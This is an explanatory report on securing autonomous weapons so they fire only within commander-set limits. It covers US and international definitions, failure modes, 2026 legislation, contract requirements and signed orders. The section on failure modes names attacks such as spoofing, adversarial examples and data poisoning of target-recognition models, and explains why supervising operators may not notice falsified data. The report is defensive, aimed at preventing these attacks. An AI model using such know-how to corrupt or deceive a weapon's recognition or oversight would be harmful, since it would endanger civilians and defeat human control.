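# Cybersecurity for weapons that must act only within human-set limits

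## How a weapon is given limits and how the limits can be broken

A cyber-physical weapon system is a weapon whose software reads sensors and controls physical actions such as moving, aiming or firing. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), gives the Phalanx as the best-known example. This radar-guided gun, in service with the US Navy since 1980, searches for, tracks and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. Militaries have mostly used such guns against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now allows weapons to recognise more kinds of target in more complicated surroundings, and Sari expects their use to spread as a result.

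People keep control of these weapons partly by setting engagement limits, which are the targets, area, time window and conditions for which they authorise force. These limits matter most when no person chooses each shot. The weapon stores them as data, and its software applies them to sensor readings. Anyone who can tamper with the data, the software or the readings may therefore be able to make the weapon fire outside the limits its commanders set. Cybersecurity for these weapons means preventing such tampering, and detecting and containing it when prevention fails.

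### From an order to the release of force

An invented example is an interceptor that guards a military base against one-way attack drones, which are small uncrewed aircraft that carry explosives and crash into their targets. A commander authorises it to engage only fixed-wing drones, within 5 km of the base, for 30 minutes. An operator watches a screen and can abort at any time. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 5 km in 100 seconds, so if several arrive together, the operator has little time to approve each shot. This lack of time is the usual reason for letting a machine choose individual targets.

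The operator enters the limits from the commander's order at a console, which sends them to the interceptor over a cable or a radio link. The interceptor's computer receives and stores only a few values to represent the commander's intention: a centre point and a radius, a start time and a duration, and a permitted class of target.

A radar then measures the range, direction and speed of objects in the air, a camera supplies images, a satellite navigation receiver gives the interceptor's own position and a clock gives the time. A target recognition program, often a machine-learning model trained on example images and radar returns, uses the radar and camera data to label each object as, for example, a fixed-wing drone, helicopter, crewed aircraft or bird, usually with a score for how well the object fits the label. In the decision step, another program compares the label, location and time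 with the stored limits. If all of them meet the limits and no abort has arrived, the program sends a release command and the launcher fires.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to strike), works in much this way. According to Sari, it searches a predefined area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. People chose the kind of target when they built the library and drew the area, and the weapon finds a specific target of that kind. Sari also points out that this is only a small part of target selection. In NATO's targeting process, staff identify candidate targets, check the intelligence on them, assess their legality and rank them before anyone attacks. A deployed weapon performs only the last few steps, so its final comparison can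 be no better than the target profile that the earlier steps produced.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype that can fire without operators' input but lets them stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still track, identify and prioritise objects, time its shot and home in by itself, as long as a person chooses the target.

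Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what counts as a selected target. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, while a model of aircraft is only a class. The interceptor is autonomous because its commander has chosen a class, fixed-wing drones, and the machine picks the individual targets. It is also operator-supervised, because the operator can abort. American policy treats this as a familiar use of autonomy. The department exempts supervised weapons from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons if they defend occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects.

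The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, matches the categories to commonly used terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous one has a human "out of the loop". The definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets and very little on how advanced the technology is, so a simple machine can be more autonomous than a sophisticated one. Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does.

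These definitions came under pressure in 2026. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so the 2023 wording is provisional. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update carried risks, and asked how the department would mitigate them if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over force. The terms also matter in business. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action early in the year against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

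The dispute is partly about what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs whole groups of drones could soon select and engage targets in exactly the directive's sense, and the analysts want the definition to cover it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, asks only for an update.

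A United Nations group of government experts debated for years whether a weapon must identify targets, select them, or both to count as autonomous. Its November 2024 draft left the choice open with "and/or". By June 2026, according to Sari, the draft required a weapon to identify, select and engage targets, a test that fewer systems meet. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) still see no broadly agreed view. The group's definition concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons and refers to engagements that result in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad, because a system built to hit only objects can also kill when debris lands on an inhabited area. The base's interceptor would be an example.

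Whether a weapon is classified as autonomous or semi-autonomous only partly determines its security risk. Like an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous missile compares sensor data with a stored target, and an adversary can corrupt either one. Such corruption is more dangerous in an autonomous weapon because no person checks each target again before the weapon fires.

### The security goal

A little notation makes it possible to state exactly what security has to achieve. Let *x* be the true state of the world at the moment of firing: what the object is, where it is and what time it is. Let *c* be the limits. Any set of limits divides the possible states of the world into those in which force is permitted and those in which it is not. Write *S(c)* for the permitted ones. For the interceptor,

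*S(c)* is the set of all states in which the object is a fixed-wing drone at most 5 km from the base and at most 30 minutes have passed since activation.

An abort cancels *c* altogether, and from then on no state permits force. The security goal is:

For every engagement, *x* ∈ *S(c)*, where an authorised person set *c* and *c* is still in force.

A radius that an intruder typed in fails this test even if it is sensible, because no authorised person set it. Authority can also be divided, so that the operator may abort an engagement but not widen the area. The words "still in force" exclude genuine orders that no longer apply. Because the goal covers every engagement, a weapon that stays within its limits in most of them does not meet it.

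The weapon cannot evaluate this condition, since it has no access to *x*. It has only an estimate, written *x̂* ("x-hat"), which its software computes from sensor readings, and a stored copy of the limits, *ĉ*. The rule its software can actually apply is:

Release force only if *x̂* ∈ *S(ĉ)* and no abort has arrived.

Following this rule achieves the goal on three assumptions:

1. The stored limits are the genuine ones: *ĉ* = *c*, an authorised person set *c*, and *c* is still in force.
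2. The estimate is good enough: whenever *x̂* lies in *S(c)*, *x* lies there too.
3. The check controls the trigger: nothing releases force unless the comparison has succeeded.

To prove this, suppose the weapon fires. Because the check controls the trigger, *x̂* was in *S(ĉ)*. Because the stored limits are genuine, *S(ĉ)* equals *S(c)*, so *x̂* was in *S(c)*. Because the estimate is good enough, *x* was also in *S(c)*, which is the goal. So if a weapon fires outside its limits, at least one of the assumptions was false.

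### Four ways to fail

An adversary may alter the stored limits. If they change the interceptor's radius from 5 km to 50 km, its sensors and software still work correctly, but the weapon applies the wrong limit. Resending a genuine but outdated order has a similar effect. So does blocking the operator's abort, because the weapon then keeps using limits that the operator has cancelled.

An adversary can leave the limits unchanged and falsify the estimates that the weapon checks against them. One method is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so that the interceptor miscalculates its own position and therefore the position of everything it tracks. The target may also be an adversarial example, an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Long before the battle, an adversary may have used data poisoning, which means corrupting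 the training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. These failures are hard to investigate because the interceptor's log might show a fixed-wing drone at 4 km, well within the limits, when the real object was a crewed light aircraft at 7 km.

An adversary who can bypass the check can make the weapon act outside its limits, even if the stored limits and the estimate are both correct. Malicious code might skip the comparison, ignore its result or send a release command straight to the launcher.

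The limits may also have been wrong from the start. Suppose one of the base's own surveillance drones, a fixed-wing model, flies home 20 minutes into the window and the interceptor shoots it down. Every assumption held and *x* was in *S(c)*, so the security goal was met, even though nobody wanted this engagement. The fault lies in *c*, which permitted some states in which force was a mistake. The technical evidence would look the same if an authorised commander had deliberately chosen bad limits.

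This last case is a failure of human judgement or planning, and protecting the data, sensors or software would not have prevented it. The security failures are altered limits, falsified estimates and bypassed checks.

### The interceptor's attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an adversary can feed something into it, alter it or read from it. Even a modest weapon has many such points, and its builders do not control all of them. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, observed that autonomous systems depend on deep supply chains and open-source software. The systems inherit the weaknesses of those parts and may gain new ones when engineers combine them.

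| Part of the interceptor | What an adversary could do there | Way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's console and order link | Forge an order, or change one on its way | Limits altered |
| Abort link | Block the abort, so that cancelled limits stay active | Limits altered |
| Memory that holds the limits | Change the radius, time window or target class | Limits altered |
| Satellite navigation receiver and clock | Supply a false position or time | Estimate falsified |
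| Radar and camera | Supply misleading returns or images | Estimate falsified |
| Recognition model and its training data | Cause the model to mislabel objects | Estimate falsified |
| Data feeds from other sensors on the base | Insert false tracks or move real ones | Estimate falsified |
| Decision software and its updates | Remove or override the comparison | Check bypassed |
| Wiring between computer and launcher | Send a release command directly | Check bypassed |

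The table classifies each part by its most direct effect, but some parts could do harm in more than one way. A malicious software update or a tampered chip could either rewrite the stored radius or remove the comparison. The argument in CSIS's paper has a practical consequence for the row on outside data feeds. If the interceptor gets data about what is in the sky from software elsewhere on the network, its attack surface includes that software and everything connected to it, regardless of where lawyers draw the boundary of the weapon.

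### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers commonly divide security into three properties, which the White House also uses to define AI security. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information. Integrity means nobody has changed data or software without authority. Availability means the system and its data work when people need them.

If an adversary learns the interceptor's limits, confidentiality has failed, and the adversary can wait until minute 31 or send helicopter-type drones, which the limits exclude. This endangers the base but does not make the interceptor fire at anything it should not. Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal so that it cannot be received, reduces availability, and an interceptor without its data feeds may fail to stop an incoming drone. If integrity fails, the interceptor may fire on an airliner or a friendly aircraft.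 All three assumptions in the proof are largely claims about the integrity of the stored limits, the estimate and the path from check to trigger, so integrity comes first when the aim is to keep force within limits.

Authentication means checking that a message, signal or program comes from its stated source. It belongs with integrity because protecting an order from alteration is useless if an intruder wrote it.

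Availability cannot simply come second, though, because a weapon that never fires is useless, even though it meets the security goal, which restricts only the engagements that occur. Under the Department of Defense's directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so never engaging at all is not a solution. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The abort link must also be available to limit the use of force. Jamming the interceptor's outside data feeds may cause it to miss a drone, but jamming its abort link may cause it to fire after a person has told it to stop.

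The abort is also an example of what the White House calls controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the operator's screen displays *x̂*, the same estimate that the software uses. If an adversary has falsified the estimate, the operator may also see a fixed-wing drone at 4 km and have no reason to abort. A human supervisor provides an independent check only to the extent that they have another source of information, such as a second sensor, a flight schedule or a telephone call to air traffic control.

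### Attacks and accidents

A wrong engagement can look the same whether or not an enemy caused it. The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" for both cases, and its list of causes includes human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes as well as cyber-attacks, spoofing, decoys and supply chain infiltration. This makes sense for a commander who wants to prevent unintended engagements, because the victims are the same in either case. But engineers have to separate accidents from attacks, because protections that work well against accidents can be nearly worthless against an opponent.

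Safety margins are a simple example. Suppose the interceptor's estimate of a target's distance is never off by more than 50 metres in ordinary conditions. If the software compares that estimate with the 5 km limit, it could permit a shot at 5.05 km. The designers can prevent this by having the software refuse any shot at an estimated distance beyond 4.95 km, which reduces the defended area by about 2 per cent. This margin is enough for ordinary errors caused by instruments and weather. But an adversary who controls the position signal can shift the estimate by several kilometres, and a margin large enough to cover that would give up most of the defended area.

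Redundancy has the same problem. If the radar and the camera each mislabel one object in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel about one object in a million. But an adversary has an incentive to remove that independence, for instance by attacking the one computer that processes data from both sensors. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack defeats several safeguards or many weapons at once. The chance that both labels are wrong would then be the chance that someone carries out the attack and succeeds, rather than one in a million.

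Test statistics are also weaker evidence about deliberate attacks than about random faults. A thousand trials without an error give some evidence about how often random faults will occur under similar conditions, but much less about an opponent who searches for the one condition the trials left out, waits for the moment when it does most harm and then uses it repeatedly. Topcu and colleagues concluded that, in general, an argument that a system is trustworthy holds only in its stated context, including the assumed faults and threats. The department's own standard for autonomous weapons accordingly calls for confidence that they work against "adaptive adversaries", people who change their methods in response to the weapon.

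After an incident, it may be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. A position error of 3 km could come from a hostile transmitter, a damaged receiver or a mistake in the software that converts coordinates. What the base should do next depends on the cause. If a receiver is damaged, the base can replace it and keep using the other interceptors. A hostile transmitter may be affecting all of them, and the people responsible will probably try again.

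## What law, policy and contracts require

Many rules apply to weapon security, but few specify what an engineer must build. International law regulates attacks in general terms and has no rule written for software. National policies mention cybersecurity but usually do not specify how much is enough. A manufacturer has to deliver what its contract requires, so a duty in a treaty or policy changes the weapon only if someone makes it a contract requirement.

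### Whether states must secure their weapons

No arms treaty expressly requires states to protect their weapons against hacking or false signals. The legal scholars Kajander, Liivoja and Naagel (2025) considered whether such a duty follows from four existing rules: the ban on indiscriminate attacks, the duty to take precautions in attack, the duty to review new weapons and the right to life. The first three are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but accepts some of its rules as customary law and reviews its own weapons as a matter of policy.

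The protocol prohibits attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. It defines "attack" to include violence in defence, so the interceptor's shots count. This arguably creates a duty to secure the weapon, because users do not really direct a weapon whose limits any intruder can rewrite. It is hard to decide how vulnerable a weapon must be to fall under the ban. An ordinary guided missile is not considered indiscriminate just because an enemy can deceive its seeker. The ban probably covers only weapons so exposed that their users cannot expect them to hit what they aim at. If an intruder took over the interceptor and fired it at an airliner, the intruder would arguably be the attacker, and the ban would apply to the intruder and not to the base that left the weapon exposed.

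The duty to take precautions fits the problem better. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose their weapons to minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the interceptor needs a working abort link. If a commander has a second interceptor that does not rely on satellite signals, and knows that an enemy is falsifying those signals near the base, using the second interceptor looks like a feasible precaution. But states generally read "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account, and a commander with drones two minutes away cannot wait for a software patch. The rule therefore applies more naturally to the decision to use an insecure weapon than to the decision, years earlier, to build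 one.

Article 36 of the protocol covers that earlier decision. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could hardly determine that for the interceptor without knowing how easily an outsider can change its target class. However, reviews traditionally consider a weapon's normal, expected use, and a state need not foresee every possible misuse. Whether a review should cover enemy interference therefore depends largely on whether such interference counts as misuse or as part of the normal conditions of war. The second view is more convincing for a weapon that receives its limits over a radio link, since armies routinely attack each other's radio links. But the article does not prescribe a review method, so one state could test the interceptor's security while another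 approves or rejects it without such a test.

The right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also applies in peacetime, when most weapons are in storage, on test ranges or guarding bases at home. States must respect life and take reasonable steps to protect it from foreseeable threats by others, such as a hacker who could seize an armed interceptor near a town. Governments disagree about how far these duties extend beyond their territory. In armed conflict, the law of war largely determines which killings are unlawful, so the right to life may add little. The duty to protect life requires only reasonable steps, so a state could fulfil it and still lose control of a weapon to a skilled attacker.

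### The United Nations principle

Governments came closest to a specific rule in 2019, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Principle (f) lists what "should be considered" when developing or acquiring new weapons: physical security, non-physical safeguards such as cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation.

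The principle is useful because it covers false data as well as hacking. But "should be considered" is a weak instruction, because a government could comply by studying the risk and then accepting it. The principle is also limited to development and acquisition, and an adversary may find a new weakness ten years after delivery. A companion principle partly fills this gap by calling for risk assessment and mitigation throughout design, development, testing and deployment.

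The principles are not legally binding, and neither is the report that the group of government experts adopted in September 2026. The group's task was to work out elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty. The convention's parties were due to consider the result at a review conference in November. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. They have mainly disputed whether to ban some of these weapons, and security has been a secondary matter.

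### The security clauses of the American directive

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy is more detailed than any of these international rules. It is an internal order that the department can revise, and it binds manufacturers only through their contracts. Arms Control Today still treated the 2023 version as current in its July/August 2026 issue. The White House set a 90-day deadline for an update, which expired by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text.

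One clause of the directive requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. The words "realistic and practicable" mean that designers need not plan for an enemy who can do anything. The directive does not define which countermeasures qualify, and the answer changes over time. An attack that needed a national laboratory when officials approved a weapon may later need only cheap commercial equipment. If the military modifies a weapon that has been through senior review, a substantial change in the expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. If only the enemy's capabilities change, the directive relies on monitoring to show that more testing is necessary.

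The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. This clause comes closest to the security goal, but the fallback helps only if the weapon or the operator detects a problem, and a false estimate may hide the problem from both.

The 2012 version of the directive warned about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The 2023 version refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which is broader because it also covers someone who blocks an abort or sends a false position without taking control of the interceptor.

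The directive requires hardware and software to be designed with safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences of interference. An interceptor near a civilian airport therefore needs stronger protection than one on an empty range. Anti-tamper mechanisms prevent or delay attempts to open, study or modify a component. The American military developed them largely to protect the technology in captured or exported equipment, so a weapon can have good anti-tamper protection and still accept a forged order over its radio link. For weapons that use AI, the directive also requires resilience against "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

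Senior officials check these points twice for weapons that need their review. Before formal development, they verify that the design addresses failures through safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures. Before fielding, they verify that the military has implemented those measures and can detect changes in the weapon's data inputs, surroundings and use. The base's interceptor is exempt from the senior review, but the design requirements still apply to it, and the ordinary acquisition process has to enforce them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons in urgent military need.

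The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Its security clauses cover the interceptor but may not cover a separate air surveillance program that sends it tracks, even though a false track could cause a wrong engagement.

### Two Senate bills and the 2027 defence act

Members of Congress proposed in June 2026 to put much of this policy into law. Senator Adam Schiff's bill is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed the Coons–Reed bill when it drafted the autonomous weapons section of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy.

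| Matter | HALO Act | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI in decisions about force | Autonomous weapons and military AI capabilities |
| Engagement limits | The weapon may not expand or modify them without explicit human authorisation | The weapon keeps to time and area, or else stops or asks an operator |
| Cybersecurity and anti-tamper | A design duty, also checked at review | Checked at review |
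| Deception of AI | Design must resist adversarial attacks and spoofing | No separate clause |
| Reviewers | Three senior officials at each stage | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
| Life of an approval | Until the weapon or expected countermeasures materially change | Three years |
| Cyber testing | Every quarter | Repeated, if relevant to the mission |
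| Weapons already in use | The military must stop using any it cannot certify | The military must verify them again |

In the two bills, only the HALO Act's clause on limits directly addresses the first type of failure, a change to the stored limits. The Act does not specify how the weapon should recognise the person authorising a change, which is the harder problem when an intruder may be imitating a commander.

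A small change of wording makes the Coons–Reed clause on limits weaker than the directive. The directive requires that a weapon be designed to stay within its time and area limits, and that it stop or consult an operator if it can't. The bill requires reviewers to verify only one or the other. Read literally, it could allow a weapon with no built-in area limit to pass if the weapon halted at some point to consult an operator. The senators may not have intended this, but a manufacturer could rely on it.

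Both bills largely exempt weapons like the base's interceptor. The Coons–Reed bill excludes from its policy, review and testing rules operator-supervised weapons that strike objects to intercept sudden or massed attacks. If Congress passed that wording, the interceptor's cybersecurity would still depend on the department's own policy.

The HALO Act exempts supervised base defences from senior review unless their engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Another clause lifts all the design duties, including cybersecurity, when a person would not have time to authorise each shot and death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. The testing duties would remain. This second exemption lists defences against incoming munitions and, separately, "unmanned aircraft systems", which could mean defences against drones or the drones themselves.

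Exempting a weapon from security requirements because it is unlikely to hurt anyone is somewhat circular. An interceptor that reliably hits only small drones over empty land poses little danger to people, but only while nobody can alter its limits or make an airliner look like a drone. Whether a death is "reasonably foreseeable" therefore depends partly on the weapon's security, which the exemption removes from the design duties.

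The committee's own text combined the Coons–Reed bill with parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. According to Arms Control Today, the text would write the directive's existing review process into law. It would also require operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of target selection data and logic. Like the HALO Act, it would create a central collection of incident reports, and this collection would include near misses. Investigators need such records to distinguish an attack from an accident, but the records serve this purpose only if an intruder cannot edit them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the text would also prohibit lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human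 judgment", a phrase the directive uses but does not define.

None of this was law by 8 December 2026. The Senate referred the HALO Act to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June. The committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. On 14 July, a procedural vote to take up the bill failed in the full Senate despite a 50 to 46 majority in favour, as LegiScan's record of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows. The House passed its own version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day. Negotiators may therefore still change or drop the June wording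 on autonomous weapons.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the House text of 8 December, contains two sections closely related to the interceptor's case. One covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, and the other the "cyber hardening" of weapon platforms. The laws already in force mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. For example, the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

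### The British approach

Britain relies more on general rules for military AI and cybersecurity than on a special review for autonomous weapons. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, so each project must show that its system meets this standard. In 2024 the ministry published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also called Joint Service Publication 936, which directs project teams on how to apply the principles.

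The ministry changed its cybersecurity rules in 2023. Previously, specialists examined a system and approved it for use, a process called accreditation. Under the newer policy, Secure by Design, a project's leaders are responsible for its cyber risk from the first concept to disposal. For the interceptor, a named person would therefore have to deal with a new spoofing technique whenever it appeared, even if nobody had modified the weapon.

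This arrangement avoids a weakness of American senior review, which takes place at two points and exempts many weapons. However, the person who accepts the security risk is often also responsible for delivering the weapon on time and within budget, and so has a reason to judge the risk acceptable. An outside reviewer has less of a conflict of interest, but also knows less about the system and may leave before a problem appears. A project could use both methods.

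### From a duty to a testable requirement

"The system shall be secure against cyber-attack" is a poor contract requirement, because no finite test could show that a manufacturer had met it. Engineers can derive a better requirement by working backwards from an outcome that everyone agrees is unacceptable. One established method is system-theoretic process analysis, which came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and which engineers first used for safety and later extended to security. Its users list the commands that people or software give, called control actions, and ask how each could contribute to the outcome. A command may be missing, come when it should not, come at the wrong time, or last too long or too briefly.

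For the interceptor, the unacceptable outcome is that it fires at something outside its engagement limits. Three control actions could lead there.

| Control action | How it could lead to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Setting the limits | The interceptor accepts limits that no authorised person set, or limits that are out of date |
| Commanding release | The launcher receives a command although the comparison failed, or the comparison succeeded on false data |
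| Aborting | The abort never arrives, or arrives after the shot |

The first row leads to this requirement:

> The interceptor shall apply a set of limits only after verifying that an authorised person issued it, that nobody has altered it and that no later order has replaced it. It shall reject any other set, keep the current valid limits until they expire, and alert the operator within one second.

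Under the second sentence, the interceptor keeps its current limits when it receives an invalid order. If it locked its launcher instead, an enemy could disable the base's defence by sending meaningless messages. Keeping the current limits creates a smaller problem. If a commander orders a smaller area and an enemy corrupts the order on the way, the old, larger area stays in force. The alert gives the operator a chance to abort, and the 30-minute expiry limits the damage if they do not. A project might reasonably choose differently for a weapon near a busy airport.

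An acceptance criterion specifies what evidence will show that the manufacturer has met the requirement. The numbers here are invented, like the interceptor:

> Testers send 10,000 forged, altered or outdated orders. The interceptor accepts none and raises every alert on time. Testers then send 1,000 valid orders, and it accepts at least 999 of them within two seconds. An inspection of the design confirms that no other connection can change the stored limits.

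The test with valid orders is included because an interceptor that rejected everything would pass the first test. If the true chance of accepting an invalid order were 3 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no acceptances in 10,000 independent attempts would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5 per cent. Seeing none is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, but only for orders like the ones the testers sent, and an adversary will look for a different kind. The design inspection partly compensates for this because it can rule out whole routes to the stored limits, such as a forgotten maintenance port, that no number of test messages would reveal.

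This requirement supports only one of the three assumptions behind the security goal, that the stored limits are genuine. The other two, the accuracy of the estimate and the control of the trigger, need their own requirements. The requirement still gives the manufacturer something to build and the government a reason to refuse delivery if it isn't met.

### What contracts have contained

Weapon contracts have often lacked cybersecurity requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined five American weapon programmes in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021). Three of the five contracts had no such requirements when the government awarded them. GAO also found contracts that omitted acceptance criteria or did not specify how the government would verify that the contractor had met a requirement.

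The Pentagon already had cybersecurity policies that applied to these weapons, but the contracts did not reflect them. Five programmes are too few to show how common this problem was across the department. If a contract is awarded without a requirement, the government usually has to negotiate and pay to add it, and by then the manufacturer may have chosen a computer or radio that cannot support it. GAO found that only the Air Force had issued detailed guidance on writing cybersecurity into weapon contracts, and recommended similar guidance for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

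In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework, the process by which officials select security controls for a system, assess them and authorise it to operate. The department criticised the old process as too dependent on static checklists and manual work. The new one has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. It emphasises automation, continuous monitoring and the ability to keep working under attack. Starting at the design phase could help with the problem GAO found, because engineers would consider threats before the government fixed the contract's terms. But someone still has to write the interceptor's requirement and its acceptance criterion, because the construct is only a process for managing risk.

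The transition also appears incomplete. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the fiscal 2027 defence bill would direct the military services to standardise and modernise the older framework. Without that change, a manufacturer that sells similar interceptors to the Army and the Navy may have to satisfy different interpretations of the same rules.

In November 2025 the Pentagon began to phase in contract clauses under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which requires suppliers to show that they protect sensitive government information on their own networks. This makes it harder for an enemy to steal the interceptor's design. The programme does not regulate how the finished weapon behaves, so a supplier with excellent office security could still deliver an interceptor that accepts forged orders. The fiscal 2026 defence act, which is in force, harmonises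 cybersecurity requirements across defence contracts and provides for demonstrations of real-time monitoring on weapon systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Monitoring could reveal an intrusion that the original requirements failed to prevent, if the interceptor's builders have designed it to record and report what happens inside it.

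## Authenticating orders, limits and software

The interceptor has to verify that each order is genuine and current, but it receives only bits over a cable or radio link, and an adversary can send any bits they like. Each order therefore carries a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate from the order but that anyone can check.

### How a digital signature works

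The commander's device holds a private key, which must stay secret. The interceptor holds the matching public key, which anyone may know. An example with small numbers shows how the keys work in RSA, one of the oldest signature methods. Suppose the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair (33, 3). To sign the message "5", meaning a radius of 5 km, the device raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 14. It sends both the 5 and the 14. The interceptor raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder: 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5. The remainder matches the message, so the signature is valid. If an intruder changes the 5 to an 8 on the way, the calculation still gives 5, which doesn't match the 8, so the interceptor rejects the order.

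Numbers this small offer no protection, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to factor them. Real devices also condense the whole order into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and sign the hash, so one signature covers the radius, the times and everything else in the order.

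Designers want signatures to be unforgeable, meaning that an adversary without the private key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new order, however many signed orders they have seen. Nobody has proved unconditionally that any practical method achieves this. These methods rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and a large quantum computer could solve the one behind RSA. A weapon that may serve for 30 years therefore needs a secure way to change its signature method. The US standards institute NIST published replacement methods in 2024.

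A simpler technique gives the commander and the interceptor the same secret key. This takes less computing and makes messages shorter. But anyone who extracts the key from a captured interceptor can forge orders, whereas a public key would only let them check signatures.

### Five checks on an order

A valid signature is not enough, because it stays valid for ever and every weapon with the same public key will accept it. The order itself has to contain more information. Suppose the commander signs this one:

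> To interceptor 7. Order number 42. Engage fixed-wing drones within 5 km of the base. Valid from 14:00 to 14:30.

The interceptor should store these limits only if the order passes all five of the following checks.

1. The signature is valid. This stops an adversary from inventing an order or changing the radius to 50 km.
2. The signer may grant these limits. This stops someone with a genuine key but too little authority, such as a technician whose key is meant for maintenance commands.
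3. The order is addressed to this weapon. This stops an adversary from taking a genuine order for an interceptor on an empty test range and sending it to one near an airport.
4. The order number is higher than the last one accepted. This stops a replay, in which an adversary records a genuine order and sends it again later.
5. The time window is open. This stops an adversary from intercepting an order before it arrives and delivering it the next day.

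The second check needs a record of each person's authority. A senior headquarters can provide this by signing a certificate, a short document that links the commander's public key to the widest limits the commander may set. If *g* stands for those widest limits and *c* for the limits in the order, the check is *S(c)* ⊆ *S(g)*, which means that the order may permit force only in situations the commander was entitled to include. A commander whose certificate allows 5 km can order 3 km but not 8 km. The interceptor then has to store only the headquarters' public key permanently, and a new commander needs only a new certificate.

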